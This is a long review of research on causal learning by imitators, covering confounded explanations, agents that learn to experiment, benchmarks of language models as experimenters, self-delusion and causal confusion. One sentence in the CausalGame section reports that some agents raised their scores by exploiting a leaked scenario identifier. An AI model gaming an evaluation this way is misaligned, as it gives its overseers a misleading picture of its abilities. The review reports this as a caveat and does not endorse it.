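| Experiment | Matched explanations that name different features | Scrambled explanations | Deconfounded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out agents, confounded game | Yes | No | Yes |
| Odd-one-out agents, ordinary game | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-3 with a planted cue | No | Within each label | Partly: cue and label are unrelated |
| Mistral-7B rating conversations | No | Yes | No |

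For the odd-one-out agents, the matched explanations rule out regularisation as the whole cause, because sentences of the same form moved the agents' choices towards different features. Training agents on scrambled sentences would show whether an extra target has a smaller effect of its own. If it does, their choices would differ clearly from those of agents trained without explanations.

The evidence on language models is less complete. Anthropic's experiment used two sets of reasons for the same cheese preferences, but none of the studies with scrambled text compared explanations that favour different features. The GPT-3 experiments lacked explanations that justify each label by the planted cue, such as "this post is offensive because it is long". If such explanations made the model rely on length more than training on labels alone did, the content of explanations would be affecting which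 feature the model uses in language models too.

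## Can a model learn to experiment by watching experiments?

An explanation that names shape can settle the odd-one-out game, but it does not help with the next game. A model given an unfamiliar system, and no teacher who understands it, needs a general method for finding causes. In 2023 Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn such a method passively, by imitating records of an expert's experiments, and then use it on systems with causal links absent from those records. They compare this to learning to be a scientist only by reading a textbook about past experiments, and then running new ones.

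### Experiment first, then pursue the goal

Their argument concerns a system of variables X₀, …, Xₙ, any of which an expert can set to a chosen value. Every record has two phases:

experiment: do(X₀ = x₀), do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ)

goal: do(Xᵢ = x), …, do(Xⱼ = x′)

The expert first sets each variable once and sees what happens to the others. It then uses the results to reach a goal, such as making X₃ as large as possible. The records cover many systems, each with its own causal graph.

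The experiment phase is easy to imitate because it is a fixed sequence that doesn't depend on the graph. An imitator that reproduces it on a new system will see how each variable affects the others there, even if no training system had those effects. It then has all the information the expert would have had at that point, so whether it acts well depends on how well it has learned to turn results into actions.

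This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which limits what can be inferred from observational data. The imitator is trained on records of interventions, from which it learns how to investigate a causal graph. In the test, it intervenes on a new graph and learns about that graph from the results.

The argument assumes a finite number of variables, all of which the agent can observe and intervene on, with no causal loops and with effects that add up. Lampinen and colleagues note that many of these assumptions are easy to change. For example, if some variables matter only in combination, the expert can also set pairs of variables (ten pairs for five variables). The expert must also base its choices on results that the imitator can see, because an expert with private knowledge causes other problems.

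Noise can also make a single trial per variable miss weak links. If a variable's random variation has a standard deviation of 0.7, one experiment that shifts it by 0.4 will often appear to have no effect. The argument shows that an imitator could succeed, but a network trained by imitation still might not.

### Five variables and a missing link

Lampinen and colleagues tested this on a task with five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph for every episode. Each variable had either no causes or one or two direct causes, with weights between −2 and 2. The value of a variable with causes was their weighted sum plus noise, and a negative total was divided by five. The agent could set any variable to 4 or −4. It had five steps to experiment, and a cue then indicated which variable to maximise. The agent, which used a transformer as its memory, learned by behavioural cloning from an expert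 that planned the best action.

In the training graphs, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although a shared cause could make them correlated. In the test, the main way to influence E was through D. The training data fit two rules equally well, "ignore D when the goal is E" and "act on the results of the experiments". The agent's architecture did not favour the second rule, because each variable had its own input and pair of actions, and the agent had no indication that D worked like the other variables.

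A small test episode shows what the experiments can reveal. Suppose that every variable starts at 0, there is no noise, C has no links, and the other variables have these arrows:

A → B (weight 1)

A → D (weight 0.5)

D → E (weight −1.5)

| Experiment | Changes in other variables | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| C = −4 | None | C affects nothing else |
| D = 4 | E falls to −1.2 | D lowers E |
| E = 4 | None | E affects nothing else |
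| A = 4 | B rises to 4, D rises to 2, E falls to −0.6 | A affects B, D and E |
| B = −4 | None | B does not affect E |

Setting D to 4 gives E a total of −6, which shrinks to −1.2. Setting A to 4 raises D to only 2, and E falls half as far as it did when D was set to 4, so D accounts for A's whole effect on E. In a record of the undisturbed system, B and E would be correlated because A influences both, but the last experiment shows that changing B would not change E.

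The best way to maximise E is to set D to −4, which gives E a total of 6. Setting E directly gives only 4, and setting A to −4 gives 0.6. The agent has not tried D = −4 in this episode, and in training it never saw D affect E.

Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four simpler strategies:

- The value heuristic repeats whichever experiment gave the goal variable its highest value. In the example it sets E to 4.
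- The change heuristic repeats whichever experiment changed the goal variable most, with the sign reversed if the change was a fall. It also sets E to 4.
- The total-correlation strategy fits a separate regression line from each variable to the goal, then acts on the variable with the steepest slope.
- The partial-correlation strategy does the same with one regression that includes all the variables at once.

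The agent earned close to optimal rewards, both when D was the best variable to set and when D lay on the path from an even better one. Its actions in the goal phase matched the expert's significantly more often than any of the four strategies did. Lampinen and colleagues plot these results from five training runs per condition but don't give exact percentages.

A high reward alone would not show that the agent used the causal structure, so it must also be compared with the heuristics. This comparison is less informative in a version of the task where negative totals did not shrink, because the agent's advantage over the heuristics was smaller. In that version, setting D to 4 in the worked example would have lowered E by 6, so the change heuristic would have found the right action.

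The agent was trained passively but still had to intervene in the test to do well. Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiment phase from both training and testing, or replaced it with one in which the agent only watched the undisturbed system. Both changes made the agent much worse, even on graphs like those in training, although watching was better than having no such phase.

The agent also needed variety in its training. The original rules allowed 1,277 graph structures. With 428 structures it generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting. It coped better with a change in the equations. After training without the shrinking rule, it still earned over 75 per cent of the optimal reward on graphs that used the rule.

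### Choosing what to test

Setting every variable in turn is impractical in a large system, and scientists usually have some idea which variables matter. A second version of the task had ten variables, of which only five were relevant in each episode. A cue marked the relevant five, and the expert experimented only on those. Lampinen and colleagues kept some of the 252 possible sets of five out of training.

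Given a set it had never seen, the agent soon learned to intervene once on each relevant variable and on none of the others. It then used the results to reach the goal, again matching the expert more closely than the simpler strategies did. The correlational strategies did very badly because, with only five experiments, there was a good chance that an irrelevant variable would happen to vary with the goal.

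On the Causal Bandits Podcast, Lampinen compared the cue to prior knowledge from the scientific literature. The agent learned to use such knowledge but did not have to work out which variables were relevant, often the hard part of planning an experiment.

### Experiments with a magic wand

The agents in these tasks received the value of each variable as a number. Lampinen and colleagues also used a version of the odd-one-out game in which the agent sees an image. In each episode, the agent earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one dimension (colour, shape or texture), but it isn't told which dimension counts. It first has three trials with a magic wand that changes an object's features. For example, it can make one object the only square, then pick it up to find out whether having a unique shape earns a reward. In a final trial without the wand, a different object is unique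 in each dimension, and the agent has to choose using what it has learned.

Imitators did as well with new combinations of features as with familiar ones. They were also tested on harder games. In the easiest games, the objects start out alike, so changing one makes it the odd one out. In the hard games, changing one object makes a different object the odd one out, so choosing the changed object is always wrong. For example, if two objects are red and two are blue, turning one red object blue leaves the other red object as the odd one out. The training games had this arrangement in at most two of the three dimensions, but the imitators still succeeded when all three had it.

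These agents also learned to predict explanations, such as that the hidden feature was shape and the object was uniquely square. Agents trained without explanations did not learn or generalise as readily. As in the ordinary odd-one-out game, agents can identify the correct dimension from the rewards alone, so the explanations must have helped them learn how to get and use that information.

All these systems are small. Lampinen and colleagues point out that real causal structures may contain many more variables, as well as loops, at least over time. The agents had few experiments to choose from (ten actions in the five-variable task), and their inputs and outputs were set in advance to match the number of variables. The experts they imitated were optimal or nearly optimal, so the agents rarely saw how to recover from a badly chosen experiment. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that learning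 only from good examples can be difficult, and leave open whether the approach would work in practice without these simplifications.

### A language model with four examples

Lampinen and colleagues next turned the wand game into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only by next-token prediction. The prompt contained four complete games, in which the correct dimension was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla then played a game in which the third dimension was correct. They tested each of the three dimensions as the one that was never correct in the examples.

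In one example game, the player turns one of three identical white striped squares pink, chooses it and earns nothing. The explanation given next is that colour must not be the rewarding dimension. The player then tests shape and texture on new sets of objects, and reasons step by step before making a final choice among three different objects. In the test game, Chinchilla chose between possible actions and wrote its own explanations and reasoning.

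Chinchilla generalised to the missing dimension when the examples included explanations and reasoning. Without either, it had some success on the two familiar dimensions but did not generalise to the missing one. Explanations or reasoning alone helped substantially, and using both gave more reliable results. When the final choice included an unexpected fourth object, the model still scored far above chance (25 per cent).

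The result depended on careful prompting. For each condition, the researchers tried ten sets of examples and kept the one that scored best on 20 games with the familiar dimensions. Prompts also worked better when the example player tested all three dimensions in a fixed order, even after finding the right one. When the player stopped as soon as it succeeded, Chinchilla did much worse, especially when texture was the missing dimension. Texture came last in the order, so none of those examples showed an experiment on texture or more than one failed experiment.

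Chinchilla could therefore choose its experiments by copying the order in the prompt. It still had to generalise how to interpret the results. For example, if changing the texture earned a reward, it had to choose the object with the odd texture. This is causal inference, but it is only part of what a scientist does. On the podcast, Lampinen took the result as a sign that the training text contained enough interventions for models to learn some causal strategies, but he thought their usual behaviour might still depend more on correlations between causal facts in the text.

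### Recent models as experimenters

Language models in 2025 and 2026 can plan their own experiments, but most have been trained with reinforcement learning as well as passive pretraining. Their results therefore reflect their training as a whole, not what passive learning can do alone.

The best language models experiment well when the problem is small enough. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) used a machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. Two of four objects matter, and the rule is either that one of them is enough or that both must be present. Players test any combinations they like, then name the objects and the rule. GPT-5 was completely right in all 24 "either" games and 22 of 24 "both" games. Among adults, 48 of 51 solved the "either" kind and 34 of 51 the "both" kind. Weaker models had much more trouble with the "both" rule. DeepSeek's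 non-reasoning model solved 11 of 24 "either" games and only one "both" game.

That game has only 32 possible answers and no noise. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether models could recover whole causal graphs of four to seven variables from small, noisy samples and a few interventions. It scored the arrows by F1, which combines the share of submitted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9 per cent, while random graphs scored 23.6 per cent. A classical algorithm followed by a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7 per cent.

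About two-thirds of the few arrows the algorithm drew were right, compared with only about a third of the models' arrows. Sonnet scored slightly higher, 36.1 per cent, when it had no interventions, so it gained little from its experiments. The samples were tiny, with at most 25 measurements per intervention, and Deb and colleagues treat their results as a check on the benchmark rather than a final judgement of the models.

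#### Right predictions from the wrong graph

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether an agent predicts correctly and whether it identifies the causes. The agent studies one crystal, then predicts the frequency of another that obeys the same hidden equations. With six variables and only observational records, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92 per cent of the time, but its causal graphs had an F1 of 0.47. With a mix of observations and its own interventions, its accuracy fell to 80 per cent while its F1 rose to 0.80. One would expect this if correlations were enough to predict the frequency but not to recover the causal graph.

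When the smaller GPT-5-mini received a well-chosen series of interventions instead of choosing its own, its accuracy on four-variable problems rose from 48 to 90 per cent, but its graphs got worse. Good experimental records may therefore not be enough, because a model can fail to extract the causal information they contain.

Confounding makes a good result even harder to interpret. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 30 models designed drones after test flights. In some scenarios, a working antenna makes a drone easier for enemies to detect, so many of the survivors have damaged antennas. A designer who sees only the survivors may strengthen the antenna, which makes drones less likely to return. This is selection bias, as in the hospital example, but here the models can try different designs and see how many drones return.

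The best model's drones survived 68.0 per cent of the time, compared with 78 to 85 per cent for the best possible designs. Written reports earned any credit for causal reasoning in only 5 to 7 per cent of sessions. Some agents also found the hidden scenario through a leaked identifier, which raised survival in those trials by an average of 18.5 points before the researchers fixed the leak. A successful design is therefore weak evidence that an agent understood why it worked.

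#### Where investigations go wrong

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave more recent models a harder version of this problem. Agents had 15 experiments to find out why a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, was failing and to recommend a fix. Each system had about 25 controls, and the records could be confounded or filtered. A program assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses was of little use. A fix counted as working if it achieved at least 90 per cent of the best possible improvement.

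The table shows how often three leading models reached each stage in their first run on 54 systems. A "true lever" is a control that acts on the cause of the failure.

| Model | Tested a true lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% |

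The GPT-6 models nearly always tested the right control by itself, which separates its effect from those of the other controls. But they often then failed to find the right dose or the second control that the fix needed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, partly because confounded records can suggest moving a control the wrong way. When confounding reversed the apparent direction of an effect, GPT-6 Astra found a fix in 56 per cent of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 39 per cent, though each figure is based on only 18 attempts. No model fixed more than 6 per cent of the systems with two independent causes.

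A simple script ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, then tested them. It fixed 51 per cent of the systems, nearly as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 53 per cent over three runs. Correlations can be a useful guide to what to test, as long as the conclusion comes from an experiment.

Other evidence is mixed on whether the main weakness is in choosing experiments or in understanding them. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, analysed 6,727 investigations by 13 models, which had to find the direct causes of an outcome. An agent can tell direct causes from indirect ones by changing one variable while holding the others fixed. In the five-variable example above, A affects E, but changing A while D stays fixed makes no difference to E, so this experiment would show that A has no direct effect.

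The agents seldom ran controlled experiments. In systems with linear effects, they ran them only at the highest budget, and then in only 15 per cent of investigations. Raising the budget 125-fold increased their success at finding the causal structure from 17 to 78 per cent, mainly because they tested more variables. One model found the right structure in 14 of 15 systems when given data from controlled experiments, but in only 9 when given the same amount of less controlled data.

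Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4 per cent of the errors they could classify in linear systems to experimental design. They count an error this way if the agent never made a comparison that could isolate the effect. But these systems have no hidden variables, so an agent can also isolate an effect by adjusting observational data for the other variables. In 80 per cent of the linear investigations with stored observational data, the agent had enough data to identify the causes but did not do the necessary analysis. Many of the "design" errors were therefore also failures to use data the agent already had.

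*Unsatz*, by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), points more clearly to a problem with forming hypotheses. Agents buy experiments on a simulated system, such as an ecosystem with hidden resources, and write a program to model it. The program must then predict what happens under new conditions and interventions. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while the other seven models solved between 17 and 24. In 55 per cent of the failures, the agent's experiments provided enough data to fit the true program once the researchers supplied its structure.

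That test sets a low bar for the agents' experiments, because data good enough to fit the right equations may not be good enough to suggest them. But better data alone fixed few of the failed programs. When Ji and colleagues refitted other agents' failed programs to the experiments GPT-6 Astra had run on the systems it solved, only 11 of 197 passed. The results probably differ from those of *Causal Discovery Bench* because agents there knew which kinds of equation were possible and had to isolate effects, while agents in *Unsatz* had to think of the hidden variables and equations themselves.

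Agents also do worse when they have more decisions to make. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests agents that must act to find things out, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4 per cent of tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 35.7 per cent. On tasks where the agent also had to decide what to try, how often and when to stop, their success rates were 30 and 10 per cent.

#### What helps them

Chinchilla needed explanations in its prompt, and newer models still benefit from some kinds of guidance. In *CausaLab*, agents typically stopped with about half their interventions unused, and those that failed often submitted equations that contradicted their own data. Telling GPT-5-mini to check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable problems from 48 to 60 per cent. A five-step procedure in *Causal Discovery Bench* led three models to run controlled experiments that they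 never ran unprompted, but they still performed worse than stronger models.

Record-keeping also affected performance in *ACED*, where agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra both fixed the system and explained the failure correctly in 56 per cent of cases, up from 41 per cent, but GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve.

Knowledge from an earlier investigation can also help. In *Unsatz*, some agents began with a correct program for a related system, which either an earlier agent had discovered or the researchers had supplied. When the new system shared a mechanism with the related one, these agents solved it in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without a correct program. When the new system lacked that mechanism, almost all the advantage disappeared, with 2 successes in 42 attempts compared with 1 in 64.

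## What goes wrong when an imitator starts to act?

A model can predict an expert's actions as well as the data allow and still act badly. The expert's actions are evidence about facts the expert knows. When the model acts in the expert's place, it doesn't know those facts, but it still treats its own actions as evidence about them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion.

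### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. The imitator learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that someone opens and o what they find. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so P(θ) = 1/2. The expert opens each box in half of the records, so an imitator that copies these frequencies picks at random. Suppose it picks box 1. Before it looks inside, Bayes' rule gives

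P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

P(prize | a = 1) = 1

That is the right prediction about the expert, who never opens the wrong box. It is wrong about the imitator, whose choice had nothing to do with where the prize was. Treating the choice as an intervention removes the arrow from θ to a, so the choice carries no information about θ:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

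P(prize | do(a = 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a = 1) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The general formulas, for a player who has also seen the result, show where the two calculations differ:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The interventional update drops the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would choose a. A model may therefore learn about θ from the effects of its actions, but not from having taken them.

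The mistake only does harm when the imitator has to choose more than once. In a game with only one move, the imitator wins half the time whatever it predicts.

### How one guess becomes a habit

Ortega and colleagues' next example is a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing.

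| | Probability that arm 3 is the best |
|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% |
| After the pull, treated as if the expert had made it | 33% |
| After the pull, treated as an intervention | 8% |

An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. The imitator treats its own pull of arm 3 as an expert's, so the pull multiplies its odds that arm 3 is best by six. The failure divides those odds by only three, so the imitator becomes more confident in arm 3 after losing.

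Ortega and colleagues simulated an imitator that treated its own past pulls either as evidence or as interventions, with three runs of 20 pulls for each. Arm 1 was the best. When the imitator treated its pulls as evidence, it chose arm 3 in 19 of the 20 pulls in one run, winning five times, and mostly chose arm 2 in another. It settled on arm 1 only in the remaining run. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of every run.

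More experience does not always help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran the game for 2,000 pulls with different error rates for the expert and the feedback. An imitator that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. One that treated them as evidence often repeated its first arm indefinitely, and so was right in only a fifth of games. A small change in either error rate could make the difference between success and failure. The arithmetic above may explain this. If the feedback were right 95 per cent of the time instead of 75, a failure would divide the odds by 19, more than cancelling the factor of six. An expert that makes more mistakes is also safer to imitate, because each pull is weaker evidence about which arm is best.

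These imitators calculated their probabilities exactly, but trained networks make the same error. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) trained a recurrent network on the five-armed game by behavioural cloning, with fresh demonstrations for every update. The network's choices closely matched those of the exact calculation that includes P(a | θ). The error arose because the network had learned to predict the expert almost perfectly, so a larger model or more records of the same kind would only bring it closer to the same faulty policy.

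The imitator cannot ignore its past actions, because a player who does not know which arm produced a payout learns nothing from it. It has to use the action to interpret the result without treating its own choice of that action as evidence about the hidden fact. Self-delusion matters less when the results quickly reveal the hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues expect it to be worst when the expert is consistent and the environment is noisy.

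### Asking the expert

Ortega and colleagues' proposed cure is to let the model play during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact looks on. The model receives two signals:

- For observations, the signal is factual. The model predicts what it will see, the environment shows it, and the loss is −log P(oₜ | history).
- For actions, the signal is counterfactual. The model predicts the expert's action, then samples its own action and carries it out. The expert reveals the action āₜ that they would have taken at that point, and the loss is −log P(āₜ | history).

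The history contains the model's actions and their results, while the expert's answer enters only the loss. In the game with the boxes, the model opens the wrong box in half of its training rounds, so it learns to predict a prize with probability one half. In the game with five arms, its first pull is no more likely to land on the best arm than on any other, so it learns not to treat that choice as evidence of which arm is best. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model that minimises both losses treats all its past actions as interventions.

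A fixed set of records cannot supply the counterfactual signal. If the expert pulled arm 2 and the model pulls arm 3, the record does not show what reward arm 3 would have given or what the expert would have advised next. The model can't switch to a record that starts with arm 3, because a different arm may have been the best in that game. Even a collection of every possible sequence would not help, because the records that start with arm 3 would still come disproportionately from games in which arm 3 was the best, which is the same confounding as before.

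An older method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), also queries the expert. The imitator acts, the expert says what to do in each situation the imitator reaches, and these answers are added to the training data for the next round. DAgger was designed for a different problem, in which small mistakes lead an imitator into situations the expert never visited. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem fades if the imitator can predict the expert exactly, whereas self-delusion remains.

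DAgger also works well against self-delusion. Vuorio and colleagues tested it on a simulated spacecraft whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, and on two running robots with a hidden target speed or destination. DAgger soon performed almost as well as an imitator that was given the hidden information, while plain behavioural cloning did much worse. In similar tests with running robots, Swamy and colleagues found that giving the imitator the last five steps made behavioural cloning worse on average, but not DAgger.

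Experts are often expensive, and nobody wants to put a human driver into every dangerous situation a learner might create. Vuorio and colleagues therefore let the imitator explore the environment alone and learn to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responded. It then applied the same inference to the expert's records and cloned the expert's behaviour for each inferred value. The method matched DAgger on two of the three tasks and came close on the third without asking the expert anything, though the imitator still had to act during training.

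### The brake light

An imitator can also go wrong when no variable is hidden from it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from a camera that shows the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for several frames, so the light is already on in most recorded frames of braking, and the rule "brake when the light is on" fits nearly all the data. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the rule gives it no cue to start braking. A model trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives better even though it has less information.

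To test this, de Haan and colleagues used two control tasks and three Atari games. Some imitators were given the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. Others had the same network and demonstrations without that clue. All predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly. The rewards of imitators without the clue approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Imitators with the clue needed many more demonstrations or failed altogether. In Pong, the imitator with the clue predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse.

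De Haan and colleagues also reproduce figures from an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game, where some models could see the car's past positions:

| | Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

A developer who chose between the two by their prediction error would pick the one that crashes nearly twice as often.

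The solution is to find out which features the expert uses. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so de Haan and colleagues trained a single network with random sets of features masked. They then searched for the best set, either by letting the network act in trial episodes and comparing total rewards, or by asking the expert about situations where different sets led to different actions. On the two control tasks, tens of trial episodes were enough to find the right features. Expert queries were also efficient there, while DAgger needed hundreds of queries on one task and tens of thousands on the other to earn similar rewards. In the Atari games, only the trial episodes helped.

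In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe a method that varies the system's starting state and uses the results to decide which features to mask. It uses neither expert queries nor rewards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks a feature that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control systems.

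### Hidden causes and visible distractions

Causal confusion and self-delusion can both make an imitator repeat itself, so they can look alike from outside. Causal confusion often appears as what *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem, in which the previous action is a misleading clue to the next one. In self-delusion, the gambler choosing among five arms also repeats its last action, but only because it treats that action as evidence of which arm is best.

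The two cases differ in what the records contain. The camera shows the pedestrian, who causes the braking, and in some frames the pedestrian is visible while the light is still off, because the light comes on only after the driver decides to brake. This is partial confounding, as in the photographs of birds on mismatched backgrounds, and the model can solve it by using a different visible feature. In the game with the boxes, the cause of the expert's choice is missing from the records, so there is no better feature to use. Covering the dashboard helps the driving model, but hiding the gambler's past pulls would make its winnings impossible to interpret.

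Researchers do not agree on how to describe causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work attributed it to covariate shift, a change in the situations the model encounters, caused by feedback from its own actions. The two accounts are compatible in the driving example, where the light is a bad guide because the model's own driving determines when it comes on. The 2026 paper describes the problem as unsolved. Robot policies, for instance, can tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Unless researchers could query an expert, they have needed a separate fix for each case, and none of these fixes has been shown to work on another.

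### Why imitating experiments can work

Lampinen and colleagues' imitators learned to experiment from records alone, and they avoided self-delusion because their expert used no hidden knowledge. The expert experimented in an order that did not depend on the causal graph, then acted on results that the imitators could also see.

Let θ be the causal graph in the formula for P(θ | a, o). If the expert's choice depends only on what the imitator can also see, P(a | θ) has the same value for every graph and cancels out. Treating the action as evidence then gives the same answer as treating it as an intervention. The box game would also not mislead the imitator if the expert did not know where the prize was and always tried box 1 first.

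An expert who already knew the graph could skip the experiments and set the best variable. Its imitator would have to guess which variable to set and could then treat that guess as evidence about the graph. So the best demonstrations for an imitator may come from someone who knows no more than it does and shows how to find out. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) offers some support from language models that recommend options to users. One model learned from the recommendations of an ideal reasoner with limited evidence, and another from the true answers. When the researchers altered the models' internal representations of a user's preferences, the first model's recommendations responded more, apparently because it had learned to rely more on the evidence.

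### What records alone can still provide

Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning to imitate a better-informed expert from records alone, and later work has solved it only under strong assumptions. Vuorio and colleagues prove that records are enough if each one is infinitely long, includes every action in every situation infinitely often, and has a hidden fact that never changes. Each record then shows how the environment responds for one value of the hidden fact. The imitator can infer the hidden fact by comparing these responses with the ones it gets, without treating its own actions as evidence about that fact, as it would the expert's.

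Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, consider records that also contain noise the expert knew nothing about. In their example, airline staff set ticket prices using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the data leave out. Changes in operating costs then push the recorded prices up or down without the staff knowing. In symbols,

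aₜ = π(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ

where aₜ is the recorded price, π the expert's policy, sₜ the visible state, uₜ what only the expert knows and εₜ the effect of costs. The same costs also affect the visible state, so behavioural cloning mistakes some of their effect for the expert's policy.

Shao and colleagues assume that cost changes no longer matter after k steps. Anything that happened more than k steps ago is then unrelated to today's noise, although it still helps predict today's state. They look for an imitator π̂ that satisfies

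E[aₜ − π̂(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where hₜ is the history up to step t. In other words, the imitator's errors must average zero for every possible older history. This is a form of instrumental-variable regression, a standard technique in economics.

With 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, their method came closest to the expert in the ticket example and in three simulated robot tasks. Behavioural cloning did little better than random pricing, even with access to the history. The method's advantage shrank as k grew, and at k = 20 it did about as well in the ticket example as a method that ignored the expert's extra knowledge. It also assumes that the noise adds to the action, which Shao and colleagues say is often untrue in healthcare. The value of k generally can't be checked from the data.

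However, the method leaves the cause of self-delusion in place. Its target policy still infers uₜ from a history that includes past actions, as if the expert had taken them all. The method filters out noise that nobody knew about, but an imitator could still mistake its own prices for a sign that the holidays were coming.

### Self-delusion in language models

A language model's actions are the tokens it writes, and the people who wrote its training text often knew things that the text does not mention. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who named an author in the training data usually knew who it was, so once the guess is part of the text, the model may continue as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

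A model is sometimes right to treat its own words as evidence. Ortega and colleagues note that if the action came first and determined the hidden fact, the model could correctly infer the fact from its own action. For example, a model that calls the heroine of a story Anna should keep calling her Anna. But a made-up name and a guessed author look the same in the text, and next-token prediction does not distinguish between them.

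*PAST* (2026) gives a formal example in which asking an expert can work worse than passive imitation. The task is to write a string of T bits that are all the same. The teacher has a hidden bit and writes it T times, so it always succeeds. If the student writes random bits and the teacher corrects each one, the student learns nothing, because its earlier bits are unrelated to the teacher's. It succeeds with probability 2¹⁻ᵀ, or about 0.2 per cent for ten bits. A model that passively imitated the teacher's finished strings would write one bit at random, repeat it and succeed every time. Repeating the first choice works here, though it ruins the gambler, because either bit is acceptable as long as the rest match.

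Developers now train language models in a way similar to this example. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that can see a reference solution acts as the teacher for a copy that cannot. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested both copies on partial solutions that had led a 1.7-billion-parameter model to a wrong answer. The teacher recovered in 77 per cent of cases and the student in 37 per cent. Self-distillation resembles DAgger more than behavioural cloning, because the student writes the text and the teacher provides feedback on it. But the student can't copy choices that depend on a solution it can't see. At best, it matches the teacher's average behaviour across all the solutions that might apply.

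The student may also pick up the teacher's confidence without its knowledge. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) says that a teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating, and rates the bare final answer as the riskiest thing to show the teacher. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that learning from such a teacher can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty, which can damage its reasoning as well as its tone. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that four models did worse on a mathematics competition after being fine-tuned on 800 of their own solutions, written without expressions of doubt. The strongest model fell from 50 to 30 per cent.

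### Has anyone measured it?

Douglas and colleagues measured self-delusion directly, but in a small transformer. It learned from experts who opened padlocks with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five changed from game to game and only the experts knew them. The experts always succeeded, so the model learned to predict success after moving the last switches itself. The researchers scored the gap between its predictions of success and the true frequency, with zero meaning a match. After further training on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures, the score fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model opened hardly any more padlocks (17.1 instead of 16.3 per cent) because it still had no access to the five changing settings.

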